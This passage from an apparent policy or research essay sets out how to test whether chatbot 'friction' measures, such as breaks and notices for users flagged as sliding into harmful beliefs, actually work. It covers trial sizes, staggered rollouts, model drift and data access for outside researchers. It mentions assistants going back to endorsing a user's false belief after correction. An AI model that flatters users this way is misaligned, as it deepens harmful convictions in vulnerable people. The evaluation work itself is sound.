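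But people whom the detector wrongly flags have no such belief to weaken, so including them reduces the average effect. If only 6% of alarms are correct, the average difference shrinks from five points to 0.3, and the trial needs about 111,000 users per group. With the second check, which makes 53% of alarms correct, it needs about 1,400. A service with 2.7 million weekly users would flag enough people in a week if everyone flagged took part, and a smaller one could recruit over several months.

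### When a full trial isn't possible

A company that won't permanently leave a comparison group without friction can introduce it in one region after another, in random order, and compare regions that have it with those that don't have it yet. Everyone gets it eventually, which makes the delay easier to defend. But 20 regions provide much weaker evidence than a million individually assigned users, since an election or a terrorist attack can affect everyone in a region at once.

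The order has to be random and the comparison has to be simultaneous, because models change. When Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in October 2025, it showed about ten times as much protective as harmful behaviour. Another project had found the reverse in August for a model with the same name. If OpenAI had introduced new friction in September and compared the months before and after, it could have credited the friction with an improvement in the model. All regions therefore need to get model updates on the same day.

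Intermediate measures can give an answer sooner. A company could count how often the assistant goes back to endorsing a belief after a correction, or how many users show the one-page note to someone. The first large trial should check whether users whose conversations improve on these measures also become less sure of the belief and suffer less harm. If they don't, these measures are no better than session length for judging whether the friction works.

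Outside researchers could do much of this work if they had the data. They now depend on chat logs from volunteers or on research assistants pasting messages by hand. Companies could let approved researchers run analyses on company computers, so no private text leaves, or release only yes-or-no labels for each message. Kirgis and colleagues ask companies to provide an API that behaves like the real chat product. They point out that outsiders can't test at scale how OpenAI switches sensitive messages to another model. Researchers also need to know when a model changes.

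### Results that would count against friction

The company should publish in advance which results would make it withdraw a friction measure. Otherwise, it could switch to judging the measure by session length when the other results are poor.

One such result would be users opening more new chats on the same subject within a day of an interruption than the comparison group opened after its silent alarms. This would suggest that the friction was moving the conversation to a new chat without stopping it. It would be worse if users returned with stronger conviction. If users were on average 60% sure after a 24-hour break, similar users without one were 55% sure, and the difference was too large to be chance, the break would be increasing the conviction it was meant to limit.

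It would also be a bad sign if users remained just as convinced and used other chatbots more, particularly ones that encourage extremism. The company should also look at the people it wrongly flagged. If they stopped telling the assistant about their health or their fears after a single notice, the friction would have harmed them, and some might later need help they no longer ask for.

A small trial can easily miss a real benefit, so a finding of no difference should be interpreted carefully. But if a trial with enough users finds that the man and others like him come back from the break just as sure, and without having spoken to anyone, the company should stop imposing the break, even if their sessions have become much shorter.
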